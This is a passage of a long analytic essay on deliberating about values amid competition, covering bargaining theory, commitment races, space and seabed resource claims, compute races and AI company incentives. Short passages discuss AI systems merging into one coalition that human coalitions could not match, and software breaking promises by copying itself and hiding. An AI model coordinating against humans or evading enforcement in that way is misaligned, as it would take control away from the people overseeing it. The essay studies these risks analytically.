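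Millidge gives good reasons to doubt that competition must reduce everything to identical growth-seeking machines. But even if he is right, people who are deliberating have little protection, because the values that survived would be those that competition rewarded, whatever people had concluded. His practical advice, to align as many AI systems as possible, is more useful to them. If most systems are reasonably well aligned, they will have strong reasons to join forces against the few that are not.

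### Deliberation without competition

Dai's second criticism would apply even if the reserve plan worked perfectly. People whose AI kept them rich and safe might start to reason badly, with nothing to correct them. In his view, today's standards of argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match others' living standards. Like clothes, beliefs also signal which group a person belongs to, so they can go in and out of fashion at random.

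Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of widespread, permanent decline. He thought that violence and insecure property had been essential in many of the cases where societies went backwards, and that the reserve plan would remove both. Dai accepted that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, but said he was watching a severe decline happen. He mentioned people close to him who were certain that the US election had been stolen using hacked voting machines, and local policy debates in which people weighted arguments according to the speaker's race and sex. These examples come from a world with plenty of competition, which weakens the case for relying on competition to prevent such errors.

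Dai and Christiano also estimated how much of the future's potential value bad deliberation will lose. Dai thought it could easily be more than 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might halve the first loss but barely reduce the second. On his numbers, removing competition would lose about another 5% of the future's value, roughly as much as 28 years of existential risk at Ord's estimate of one in six per century. These are only guesses, but even Christiano considered bad deliberation about as important a problem as AI alignment, though it received perhaps a tenth to a hundredth as much investment.

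Christiano thinks the main danger behind his first 10% is that people will lock in a poor view before they have had time to reconsider it. Someone who came to believe a bad idea could ask an AI to keep them from ever changing their mind. He is therefore inclined to restrict some binding commitments that AI would make possible, even for people who want to make them. He also suggests that careful deliberators should look for choices that would make them lose in open competition, and then decide whether they still endorse those choices.

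Outsiders could watch for drift without judging a group's values. They could ask its members to make regular factual predictions and check whether those predictions became less accurate. If they kept getting worse, the group would have reason to distrust its moral conclusions too, and to postpone any decision it could not reverse.

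## Bargaining before one's values are settled

Rivals of similar strength usually gain more from a deal than from a fight, even if they want very different things. People who are still deliberating will therefore have to negotiate over resources and weapons before they know what they want them for. Christiano calls this problem value-sensitive bargaining and lists it among the ways that holding resources in reserve could fail. A group could match its rival's wealth for decades and then lose much of its own in one bad deal.

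### The disagreement point and the power to commit

What a party can get from a negotiation depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no deal. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units, and a conflict would destroy 40 of them and leave each side with 30. Neither will accept a deal worth less than 30, so they are bargaining over the 40 units that a conflict would destroy.

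John Nash, whose proof about Hex gave the strategy-stealing assumption its name, proposed a way of sharing such a gain in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He wanted a rule that wastes nothing, treats parties in identical positions alike, does not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains, and ignores options that nobody would have chosen. He proved that only one rule does all this. The parties should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If one side gets *x* units, that product is

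(x − 30)(70 − x)

An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400, the highest possible value. A 65–35 split gives only 35 × 5 = 175.

Under this rule, the split depends heavily on the disagreement point. If the deliberators neglected their defences, so that a conflict would leave them with 10 units and their rival with 30, they would get 40 units and the rival 60. But being undecided does not reduce a party's share, provided the party can say how much each deal is worth to it.

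Real negotiators can ignore Nash's rule and hold out for more. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that they can gain by giving up some of their freedom. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, with $5,000 at stake. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying at all, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

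A rival could do the same with the 100 units. If it credibly commits to fighting unless it gets 65, the deliberators can expect 35 if they give in and 30 if they refuse. They will give in, so the commitment leaves them with 15 fewer units than an even split would.

### Why being undecided can weaken a party

A party that hasn't settled its values has trouble saying which trades it would accept. Suppose a rival offers to ban factory farming throughout its territory in return for some of the deliberators' resources. If they had settled how much animal suffering matters, they could accept or refuse at once. While they are still thinking about it, they can only guess, and the offer may lapse before they finish.

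Delay can also prevent a deal that both sides initially wanted. Christiano imagines Alice and Bob talking at a comfortable pace while their AI systems compete as fast as they can. At the start, neither knows who will end up more powerful, so both would promise to treat the loser with respect. By the time they have worked out the details, one may be far ahead and have no reason to sign. He suggests that they could compromise quickly, but a rushed and precise agreement might take them far from the kind of deliberation they wanted.

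Undecided people may also be unable to combine forces as closely as AI systems with fixed goals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares such systems to two companies that can either trade or merge. To merge, the two AIs would build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then give it all their information and assets. Merged companies still have to watch their managers, but the two AIs would only have to check the new one while they were building it. If merging takes fewer resources than trading, a whole society of AI systems might merge into one.

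An AI that defers to people who are still deliberating has no finished goal to contribute to the average. Dai later pointed out that an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down could hardly merge with one that doesn't. In principle, the merged AI could give some weight to "whatever the deliberation concludes", but its other owner would have to accept a partner whose goal might change at any time. Christiano worries that AI systems with explicit goals could form one very efficient coalition that the 99 human coalitions in his example could not match.

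Critics doubt that real AI systems will have goals explicit enough to average. A system's goals may be spread across a neural network in a form that nobody can extract. Dai replied, in the LessWrong discussion *why should we expect ais to coordinate well*, that systems without explicit goals could still negotiate and jointly build successors with compromise values. Critics also object that software may be able to break promises more easily than people can, since a program can copy itself and hide, and has no body for the police to find. The parties to a merger must still bargain over how much weight each one's goals get. Two AI systems that both want 65% of the weight have the same problem as two countries that both want 65 units.

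Deliberators might gain some of the same efficiency without settling their values. Dai's later essay *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* notes that copies of an AI could coordinate easily if they all followed one person, even without explicit goals. Copies that deferred to a shared deliberation process could presumably do the same. Christiano thinks that people who want flexible influence already have reasonable ways of governing joint projects, and he doesn't expect this to be a big problem. The disadvantage would be larger for a public divided into many groups, each with its own AI and deliberation process.

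Threats create a different weakness. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and the other 1%, who hold another, threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority cannot copy this strategy, because it would lose everything it cares about if it carried out the threat. Undecided people are especially vulnerable to such threats, since almost anything they might eventually value requires the world to survive. Christiano has no strong view on how serious the problem is, though he can imagine it being a big deal.

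If the majority gives in to such a threat, it keeps 50% of the world. If it refuses, it keeps 99% unless the minority carries out the threat, so refusing is better on average as long as the chance of that is below about 49%. A majority that expects further threats should be more willing to refuse, because giving in once would encourage the next small group to try.

### Commitment races

If commitment brings power, each side wants to commit first. According to *The "Commitment Races" problem*, by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions would threaten anyone who might give in, and would give in to any credible threat against them. His model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other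 driver has just done the same.

The outcome of a commitment race depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other. An agent that keeps thinking may discover that its opponent has already committed, and will then have to yield. It therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. Slow reflection is meant to avoid such early commitments, so the race would penalise deliberation directly.

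Even parties that want only a fair deal can end up in conflict if they define fairness differently. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution, and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for.

In the 100-unit example, both rules give an even split. If one side has no use for more than 60 units, Nash's rule still gives 50–50, but Kalai–Smorodinsky gives about 53 to the side that could use more. If that side insists on 53 and the other on 50, their demands exceed the total by 3 units. The dispute then leaves each side with 30 and destroys the other 40.

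Yudkowsky doubts that sensible agents would be caught in such a race. He proposes accepting an unfair demand only some of the time. If two people are splitting $10 and one demands $6, the other should accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The first person will then average slightly less than the $5 they could have had by asking for half. If two sides are dividing 100 units and each gets 30 without a deal, the deliberators would accept a rival's demand for 65 just under 57% of the time. The rival would average slightly less than the 50 it would get from an even split. The deliberators would average about 33, only 2 less than if they always accepted.

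This works only if the rival knows about the policy before it commits. Kokotajlo agrees that agents worth calling rational would probably manage something similar, but he isn't confident that the first powerful AI systems will be that rational. Dai, who has thought about the problem since 2009, is less sure that a general solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he did not have one.

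Kokotajlo has since pointed out that the incentive to commit early depends on what the other agents are like. If most of them are known to resist exploitation, a bully wastes resources on fights, and everyone else may ally against it. Deliberators can therefore protect themselves by deciding in advance how they will respond to unfair demands, which they can do long before they agree on what the future should contain.

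### Ratification as a source of strength

A slow public process can make such a commitment credible. Schelling observed that if American officials are free to negotiate the best deal they can, their partners may hold out, expecting them to concede. But if a law limits the officials, and Congress clearly won't meet again in time to change it, the officials have a firm position that everyone can see.

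The political scientist Robert Putnam developed this idea in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with foreigners at one level, and at the other each needs approval at home from a legislature, a party or the public. Putnam calls the deals that would win this approval the win-set. A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can also force the other side to offer more. During the talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, American officials repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators.

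In the 100-unit example, suppose the deliberating public has bound its negotiators to reject anything below 45. The rival can then get at most 55.

| Rival's commitment | Deliberators' commitment | Rival gets | Deliberators get |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50 | 50 |
| At least 65 | None | 65 | 35 |
| None | At least 45 | At most 55 | At least 45 |
| At least 65 | At least 45 | 30 | 30 |

In the last row, the two demands total 110 and both sides fall back to 30. A rival that has not yet committed can safely ask for 55. If it commits to 65 instead, it gains 10 units when the deliberators' limit is a bluff and loses 25 when the limit is real. It should settle for 55 if it thinks the limit is more than about 29% likely to be real.

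The outcome therefore depends heavily on who commits first and how well each side can see what the other has done. In a research agenda on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying the other's actions takes time, they may both lock in the demand before either finds out what the other has done. A public mandate is easier to verify than computer code, since rivals can watch a parliament vote. But the mandate has to be in place before the rival commits, because a limit adopted afterwards produces the outcome in the last row of the table.

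This strength comes from having a known limit, which a completely undecided body lacks. Suppose the rival knows only that the public's limit is between 30 and 50, with every value equally likely. Its best plan is to offer 50, which the public is sure to accept. If the limit could be anywhere between 30 and 70, the rival should still offer 50, but the public will reject it half the time, and each side will average only 40. So a little uncertainty about what the public will approve can improve the rival's offer, but too much leads to conflict.

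Ratification has other risks. Putnam warns of involuntary defection, in which negotiators make a promise in good faith and their own side refuses to approve it. The US Senate did this to President Wilson when it rejected the Treaty of Versailles. A rival could also try to persuade the people who ratify, or set a one-week deadline for a body that needs a year. It would help with the deadline if the deliberators approved a limit in advance, such as a minimum share of flexible influence, and left other terms for later. So an undecided party need not get a worse deal than one that commits early, provided it has already decided what it will refuse.

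### Safe Pareto improvements

Some researchers have looked for ways to make a clash less harmful without first agreeing on a fair split. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies changes that are certain to leave nobody worse off, even when nobody can predict how the negotiation would otherwise have gone.

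Their main example has two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the territory or yield it. By default, the commissions send armies, and if both demand the desert there is a devastating war, worth −3 to each country. The parliaments could give different instructions, which are public, binding and conditional on each other:

1. Neither commission may raise an army. Each can only send its leader to demand the desert, or yield it.
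2. Each commission must treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war.

The commissions now face the same choices with the same apparent rewards, so they should behave as they would have before. They still yield if they would have yielded, but if they would have gone to war, the two leaders now turn up in the desert and nobody dies. That outcome is actually worth 1 to each country. The argument assumes that commissions never choose an option when another would be better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

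*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a related method, renegotiation. Each side hands its bargaining to a computer program. If the programs' usual strategies would clash and both sides have adopted the method, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, neither side does worse under this paper's version than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. In the 100-unit example, with commitments at 65 and 45, the deliberators would get at least 35 and the rival at least 55, instead of 30 each.

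Parties that are undecided about their values can use these methods, but they must settle several things first. They need to know that the new outcome is better for them under every view they might come to hold. This is easy to establish when fewer people would die or less property would burn. It is much harder when the substitute for war is, for example, a simulated war whose soldiers might be able to suffer.

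The deliberators also need a bargaining position that doesn't depend on the safety net. If a rival raises its demand from 65 to 69 because a clash has become less dangerous, they may be worse off than before. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects parties to join only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. The existing results also assume that each side can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments.

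One proposed method gives an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about slightly more than its owners' real interests, so that opponents threaten the surrogate goal instead. The agenda argues that this may work only if the AI adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. Cautious deliberators would naturally want a rule that AI systems may never change their values without human approval, but if a war had killed everyone who could approve, that rule could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests a narrow exception for that case.

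Finally, safe Pareto improvements protect both sides from the worst outcome, but the parties still have to choose one from many, and each will prefer those that favour it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, tested several methods on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made improvements available much more often. It also tended to make choosing between them a harder bargaining problem, because the players could use payments to compete over how the gains were divided.

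### Moral trade and agreements on procedure

Differences in values can also make deals easier. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Ord describes exchanges that are possible because people disagree about morality. A vegetarian might donate to a charity for the poor in return for a meat-eater giving up meat, and each would think the world had improved. On a larger scale, people who care most about preventing suffering might give up territory to a rival who agreed not to create suffering minds.

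Such a trade requires each side to know how much it values what it gives up compared with what it gets. Undecided people could use their present best guess, as they do in ordinary life, but they might later discover that they had given up what mattered most to them. They can limit this risk by trading for fixed periods, or by trading only things they could get back. Ord adds that each side needs to trust that the other will keep its promise, and that the other wouldn't have done the same thing without the trade. The second kind of trust is especially hard to have with ruthless rivals, who could plan something terrible in order to win concessions for stopping.

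Agreeing on how to make decisions requires settling fewer questions about values than agreeing on the outcomes. Christiano, for instance, finds it hard to see how anyone could understand the future well enough to divide up space directly, and thinks it more realistic to agree on a process of deliberation that can adapt to surprises.

These agreements are easiest to reach before anyone knows who will be stronger. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of getting 90 units or 10, and each extra unit matters less to them the more they have. If value grows with the square root of the number of units, each would value the gamble the same as a certain 40 units, so both would prefer a guaranteed 50. Once Alice has 90, she gains nothing by sharing, unless Bob can still threaten a costly conflict. An enforceable treaty to slow AI development would give them more time to reach the agreement.

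By contrast, a rival that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values the ninetieth unit as much as the first, would be indifferent between the gamble and the guarantee. Its only reason to sign would be to avoid the losses from conflict.

Even a purely procedural agreement requires the parties to decide at the start who takes part, how much weight each has, what a majority may not do to a minority, and how to detect cheating. These choices already involve values. For example, if every AI system capable of reasoning had a vote, whoever could afford to run the most copies would control the result.

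## Claims on space, the seabed and computing power

Some resources may be gone before a slow deliberation ends, however willing its members are to bargain. To find out which ones can wait, people need to ask three things about each:

- Does whoever reaches it first keep it? If so, it falls under a first-come rule.
- Can a later law, purchase or agreement reverse the claim?
- Does holding the resource give its owner power over everyone else?

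If arriving early gives nobody a lasting right, those who deliberate first lose only time. If a claim is permanent but gives no power over others, the deliberators lose that resource and carry on without it. Claims that give power over others are the most serious concern, because their owners can also refuse to give anything back.

| Resource | Does the first to arrive keep it? | Can the claim be reversed? | Power over others | Can it wait? |
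|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | No, a treaty froze claims | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Deep-seabed minerals | Increasingly | Not after mining | Little | Yes, though the minerals may go |
| Orbits and radio frequencies | Largely | Yes, unused claims lapse | Some | For a few years |
| Energy and metals elsewhere in the solar system | The law is unclear | Doubtful | Possibly decisive | Only under an agreement |
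| Distant galaxies | Yes, by default | Probably not | Little over people on Earth | Yes, if nobody launches |
| Chips, power and data centres | Partly, through early orders | Yes, for now | Possibly decisive | No |

### Races to the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models the settlement of space under a first-come rule. Small ships, or "seeds", land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that the first seed to arrive keeps the oasis, because property rights would seem hard to enforce against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies have different values and are free to act on them. After enough generations, the front of the wave of settlement consists only of colonists who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, because any who paused to build something worthwhile have fallen behind.

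Life at the front is extremely wasteful. Colonies grow fast and use what they gain to launch seeds, but on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony.

This result depends on there being many generations of colonists, so that selection has time to work. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a civilisation that sends probes directly to every galaxy it can reach, rather than spreading from star to star, and so needs only two or three rounds of copying to reach every accessible star. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, therefore doubts that large-scale settlement would waste much. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

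Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into orbit, where factories turn it into more solar collectors, which power faster mining. If processing the material takes five years, the machines use up the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The collectors could then launch the probes within hours:

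| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title depend on a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams, including its AI, and nobody knows how to build one. Armstrong and Sandberg consider 500 tonnes a reasonable upper limit for the machine's weight, which would make the launch about 17 million times slower.

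For people deciding how long to deliberate, the decades of preparation matter more than the hours of launching. On these figures, a single fusion probe would take about as much energy as the world now uses in three years. A rival would probably have to industrialise part of the solar system first, and others would notice it dismantling a planet.

### What a late start costs

Suppose two groups want the same star, 2,000 years' travel away. One launches now, and the other deliberates for 20 years first, so its ship arrives 1% later. If the groups can share the star, or settle its ownership some other way, the second group loses 20 years out of the billions for which a star like the Sun shines. Under a first-come rule, the same delay makes it lose the whole star, and the extra loss is due to the rule.

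A faster ship could make up for the delay. Sandberg shows that a ship leaving *d* years late still arrives first if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

where *L* is the distance and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the early and late ships. If the early ship travels at half the speed of light, the late one has to go only about 1% faster, which takes about 2.5% more energy. A group whose technology is improving may therefore do better by waiting. Hanson's model gives growing economies another reason to wait. In two of the cases he analyses, colonists should not launch seeds until growth at home slows down.

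But no ship can travel faster than light. The table shows the longest delay that a late ship could make up if the early ship travels at 99% of light speed, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

| Destination | Distance in light years | Longest recoverable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 | 16 days |
| A star in our part of the galaxy | 1,000 | 10 years |
| Far edge of the Milky Way | About 75,000 | 760 years |
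| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 25,000 years |

A group that deliberated for 20 years would lose any contested star within about 2,000 light years to such a rival, but could still reach more distant ones first. However, nearby resources help a group reach the rest. In another of Sandberg's examples, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a destination 200 light years away, arriving after 240 years. A weaker group would need 361 years for the same trip. If it instead spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources nearby before setting off, it can arrive first, in as little as 214 years.

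The stronger group could prevent this by claiming the nearby resources first. When both groups have reached the limits of technology and can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins by sending faster probes to the same places. The weaker group's best chance is then to launch early and in secret. Deliberators who keep a large share of the solar system's resources and watch for launches risk much less by starting late.

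### Whether people can finish before the ships leave

A reader of Christiano's 2021 essay on separating deliberation from competition asked how the separation would work with space settlement. If everyone launched as fast as possible to stop others from getting there first, some groups would end up too far apart to ever communicate again, so they could no longer deliberate together.

Christiano was optimistic at first. He thought minds running at computer speed would have plenty of time to bargain, because they would experience an enormously long period before anyone left the solar system. The reader replied that biological humans would deliberate much more slowly, and that the first launch might well come before they finished. Christiano agreed. He expected strong global coordination before settlement began, and thought people would probably have abandoned first-come rights by then, but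 he did not know whether they would pause long enough for human deliberation to matter. This is a serious concession for proposals that rely on ongoing human reflection, because living people would need a pause or a different rule about who keeps what, whereas one-step extrapolation could produce an answer before the first launch.

The two also discussed how war might use up the resources that rivals were fighting over, if attack in space is about as strong as defence, unless the rivals paused or made an agreement before leaving. Christiano thought this might be the most likely single reason for having to settle everything in advance. Sandberg assumes that nobody would attack for gain, because owners could destroy their resources rather than surrender them. The philosopher Émile Torres argues in Nautilus that spreading through space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization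 remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply, calls Torres's picture of a war of all against all largely flawed.

Latecomers would gain little whether defence or attack is stronger. If defence is stronger, there may be peace, but the first claim is permanent. Latecomers can reverse a claim if attack is stronger, but only by fighting.

### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, bans countries from appropriating any part of space, including the Moon, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The treaty is less clear on whether anyone can own material extracted there. The United States passed a law in 2015 letting its citizens own the resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later did the same. Henry Hertzfeld of the Space Policy Institute told an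 event covered by Broadband Breakfast that property rights can exist in an area without sovereignty. On the high seas, for example, a fishing crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the water.

The comparison with fishing is weaker when the amount extracted is very large. A company that turned Mercury into solar collectors would own only extracted material, but the planet would be gone. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) notes that it is currently unclear which private uses of space would break the treaty.

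The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, support the permissive reading. Around 60 countries had signed by early 2026, though China and Russia had not. Signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They may also declare temporary "safety zones" around their operations, where others are expected to coordinate with them. Few places on the Moon have both nearly constant sunlight and ice close by, so a safety zone around a permanent base at one of them could work much like ownership.

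In August 2025 NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to speed up plans for a nuclear reactor on the Moon by 2030. He warned in the directive that the first country to build one could declare a "keep-out zone" and hinder American plans. In December, President Trump ordered a return of astronauts to the Moon by 2028. Mining is much further off. Athena, a private American lander carrying a drill to look for ice near the lunar south pole, tipped over on landing in March 2025 and shut down within about a day.

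The first-come rule already matters more in orbit. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, generally gives priority to whoever files for radio frequencies first. Large satellite networks must have 10% of their satellites in orbit within nine years of filing, half within twelve and all within fourteen, or reduce their claims. In December 2025 Chinese organisations filed plans for about 200,000 satellites. A month later, the American company SpaceX asked the US regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbiting data centres. The deadlines prevent companies from reserving orbits indefinitely without launching satellites, but they also push companies to launch before anyone has agreed on how to share the space.

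Dependence on one company may be harder to undo than any legal claim. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares today's space firms to the chartered companies of the colonial era. It argues that competing governments have a reason to be lenient with the national firms they depend on, and that reform has tended to come only after a crisis, at high cost. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that unclear rules on liability could raise the risk of war between great powers.

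### Antarctica and the deep seabed

Rivals can postpone a decision about ownership for a long time, as they have in Antarctica. By the 1950s seven countries had claimed parts of it, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959, left these claims unresolved. It banned new claims and provided that nothing a country did while the treaty was in force would strengthen or weaken an existing one, so a country gained no legal advantage by building a base before its rivals did. A later agreement banned mining indefinitely, though from 2048 any voting member of the treaty can request a conference to review the ban.

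The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims has lasted more than six decades, partly because it was easy to keep. Both superpowers took part, and nobody had a profitable way to mine under the ice.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set up a more ambitious system for the deep seabed. It declared the minerals beneath international waters the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining. To protect latecomers, the rules generally required a company from a rich country to find an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority could choose half and reserve it for itself or for developing countries. Because the company did not know which half it would keep, it had no reason to offer one good half and one poor one.

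The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Within a week, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. The Authority objected that only it could license such mining, but it had not finished its mining rules after more than a decade of work.

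The seabed system was fairer to latecomers than the Antarctic one, but it was weaker because a country able to mine had stayed outside it. Demand for the nickel and cobalt on the ocean floor then gave that country a reason to go ahead, and the Authority's slowness made the move easier to defend. A long deliberation over who owns what should therefore produce interim rules early, or impatient parties will say there are none.

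The seabed minerals themselves would not give a rival much power. Metal nodules take millions of years to form, so mining them is irreversible, but a company that collected them all could not use them to stop everyone else from deliberating.

### Chips, power stations and the Sun

Companies buy computing power instead of claiming it, but factories can make only so many advanced chips, so a large early order leaves fewer for everyone else. Such holdings are easier to reverse than a mine, because chips become outdated within years and governments can tax data centres or break up their owners. People worry about how much an owner could do with the chips before then. Computing power runs AI systems that can earn money and help design better chips, which brings the owner more computing power.

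Whether an early lead grows depends on the pattern of economic growth. Tom Davidson of Forethought points out that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that if growth kept speeding up as economies got larger, an actor that started with more than half of all resources and did not trade would take an ever larger share.

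Suppose one bloc has 60% of the world's computing power and another has 40%, and each bloc's growth rate is proportional to its size, starting at 10% a year for the larger and 6.7% for the smaller. The larger bloc's share would rise to 67% after five years, 78% after eight and 86% after nine. Shortages of energy and materials would eventually slow this growth, but a smaller bloc that deliberated for ten years could easily find that the matter had been settled without it.

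The smaller bloc might protect itself by controlling something the larger one needs. Forethought notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential or nearly essential parts of the chip supply chain, and that chip factories and their machines take a long time to build. These countries would therefore have substantial bargaining power early in a period of very fast AI progress. That power would shrink as the larger bloc built its own factories.

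Energy from space could remove the limits on growth. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country or company that captured even a small part of it could outgrow all the others without attacking them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes races for such resources among the challenges that would be hard to reverse. It is unclear whether growth on Earth will already have settled the contest. JordanStone, a researcher on AI and space, thinks one actor could outgrow the rest of the world by taking space resources, and suspects that space has first-mover advantages of its own. According to the comment on accelerating growth, space may not be special in this respect. If it isn't, deliberators should pay most attention to chips, since whoever leads in chips will probably lead in space too.

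### Dividing claims or freezing them

One way to remove a first-come rule is to divide everything in advance. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares this to insurance, which people can buy only before their house burns down. Rivals likewise have to agree before anyone knows who will be stronger. In the full article, *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the author guesses that such deals between major powers are the most promising kind and the hardest to achieve.

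*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a plan for property rights in space. In its epilogue, people can sell their claims to galaxies for assets on Earth, and those who were already rich end up with far more of the universe. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

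*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that this would make today's distribution of wealth permanent. It compares the arrangement to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. It proposes either banning such sales or allocating only the space within 1,000 light years now and each more distant shell later. The AI 2040 plan also considers allocating in stages, with 10% of resources given out now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

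Allocating in stages suits people who are still deliberating, because they can correct early mistakes. But the shells have a weakness, which Sandberg's racing example shows: whoever holds the nearby resources can reach the others first. The nearby region is also comparatively small. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the first 1,000 light years make up only a thousandth of the space within 10,000. If politics requires giving some resources to those who are already rich, distant ones would be safer to give away.

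Any division must also settle who gets a share. A reader of the critique warned that people could clone themselves to collect more shares. In a summary published by the Foresight Institute, James Bennett calls the international division of radio bands a terrible way to share a commons, because small countries receive large amounts of bandwidth that they can sell. For a latecomer, however, a reserved share is better than none. *On owning galaxies* raises a more basic doubt, arguing that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to respect human property rights, so a division might be worthless.

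Even if the AI respected these claims, somebody would have to enforce them. Punishment from another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting a superintelligent AI on every departing ship. The AI would stop settlers from seizing others' resources, endangering the universe or creating suffering on a vast scale, and would let no further ship leave without a copy of itself. The authors would delay launches until people had reflected carefully on the AI's rules. They admit that the plan is itself a lock-in and that a shared flaw could affect every colony. They would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only its narrow code. People would at least have to agree on that code before launching, though they could leave other questions about the future open.

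Freezing claims requires even less agreement. Forethought suggests postponing large-scale use of space, perhaps under a treaty that takes effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such a condition because many consider rapid expansion very unlikely in the next few decades. Agreements could also limit how many chips or power stations countries build each year. *How to make the future better*, a summary of the same essay, proposes getting countries to agree that the Outer Space Treaty already forbids anyone from keeping what they seize.

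A freeze could be temporary. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought them into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A temporary freeze in space would also need Antarctica's rule that activity creates no new rights. Otherwise, every base built during the freeze would strengthen its owner's claim once the freeze ended.

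## What AI companies do when caution costs them ground

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems and sell access to them in a crowded market. If one of them delays a model, its customers and staff can move to a rival, and governments and researchers may pay more attention to whoever is ahead. Each company can therefore expect rivals to take its place if it holds back. This is the commercial version of the objection's premise 3, and the companies' conduct in 2025 and 2026 partly tests it.

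### The price of a delay

Customers move to new models quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* describes the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety work might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

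How much revenue Anthropic would lose from a six-month delay depends on what rivals release in the meantime. The loss would not necessarily reach 80%, because customers with nothing better to buy would keep using the older models. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If developers of open models kept up their pace, and a leading company did not improve its models for four months, its customers could get equivalent models elsewhere without paying for a licence.

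Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to Claude models that users disliked and to the appeal of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though he also mentions a data-retention problem and a possible seasonal dip. Growth of 45% in three months is still very fast.

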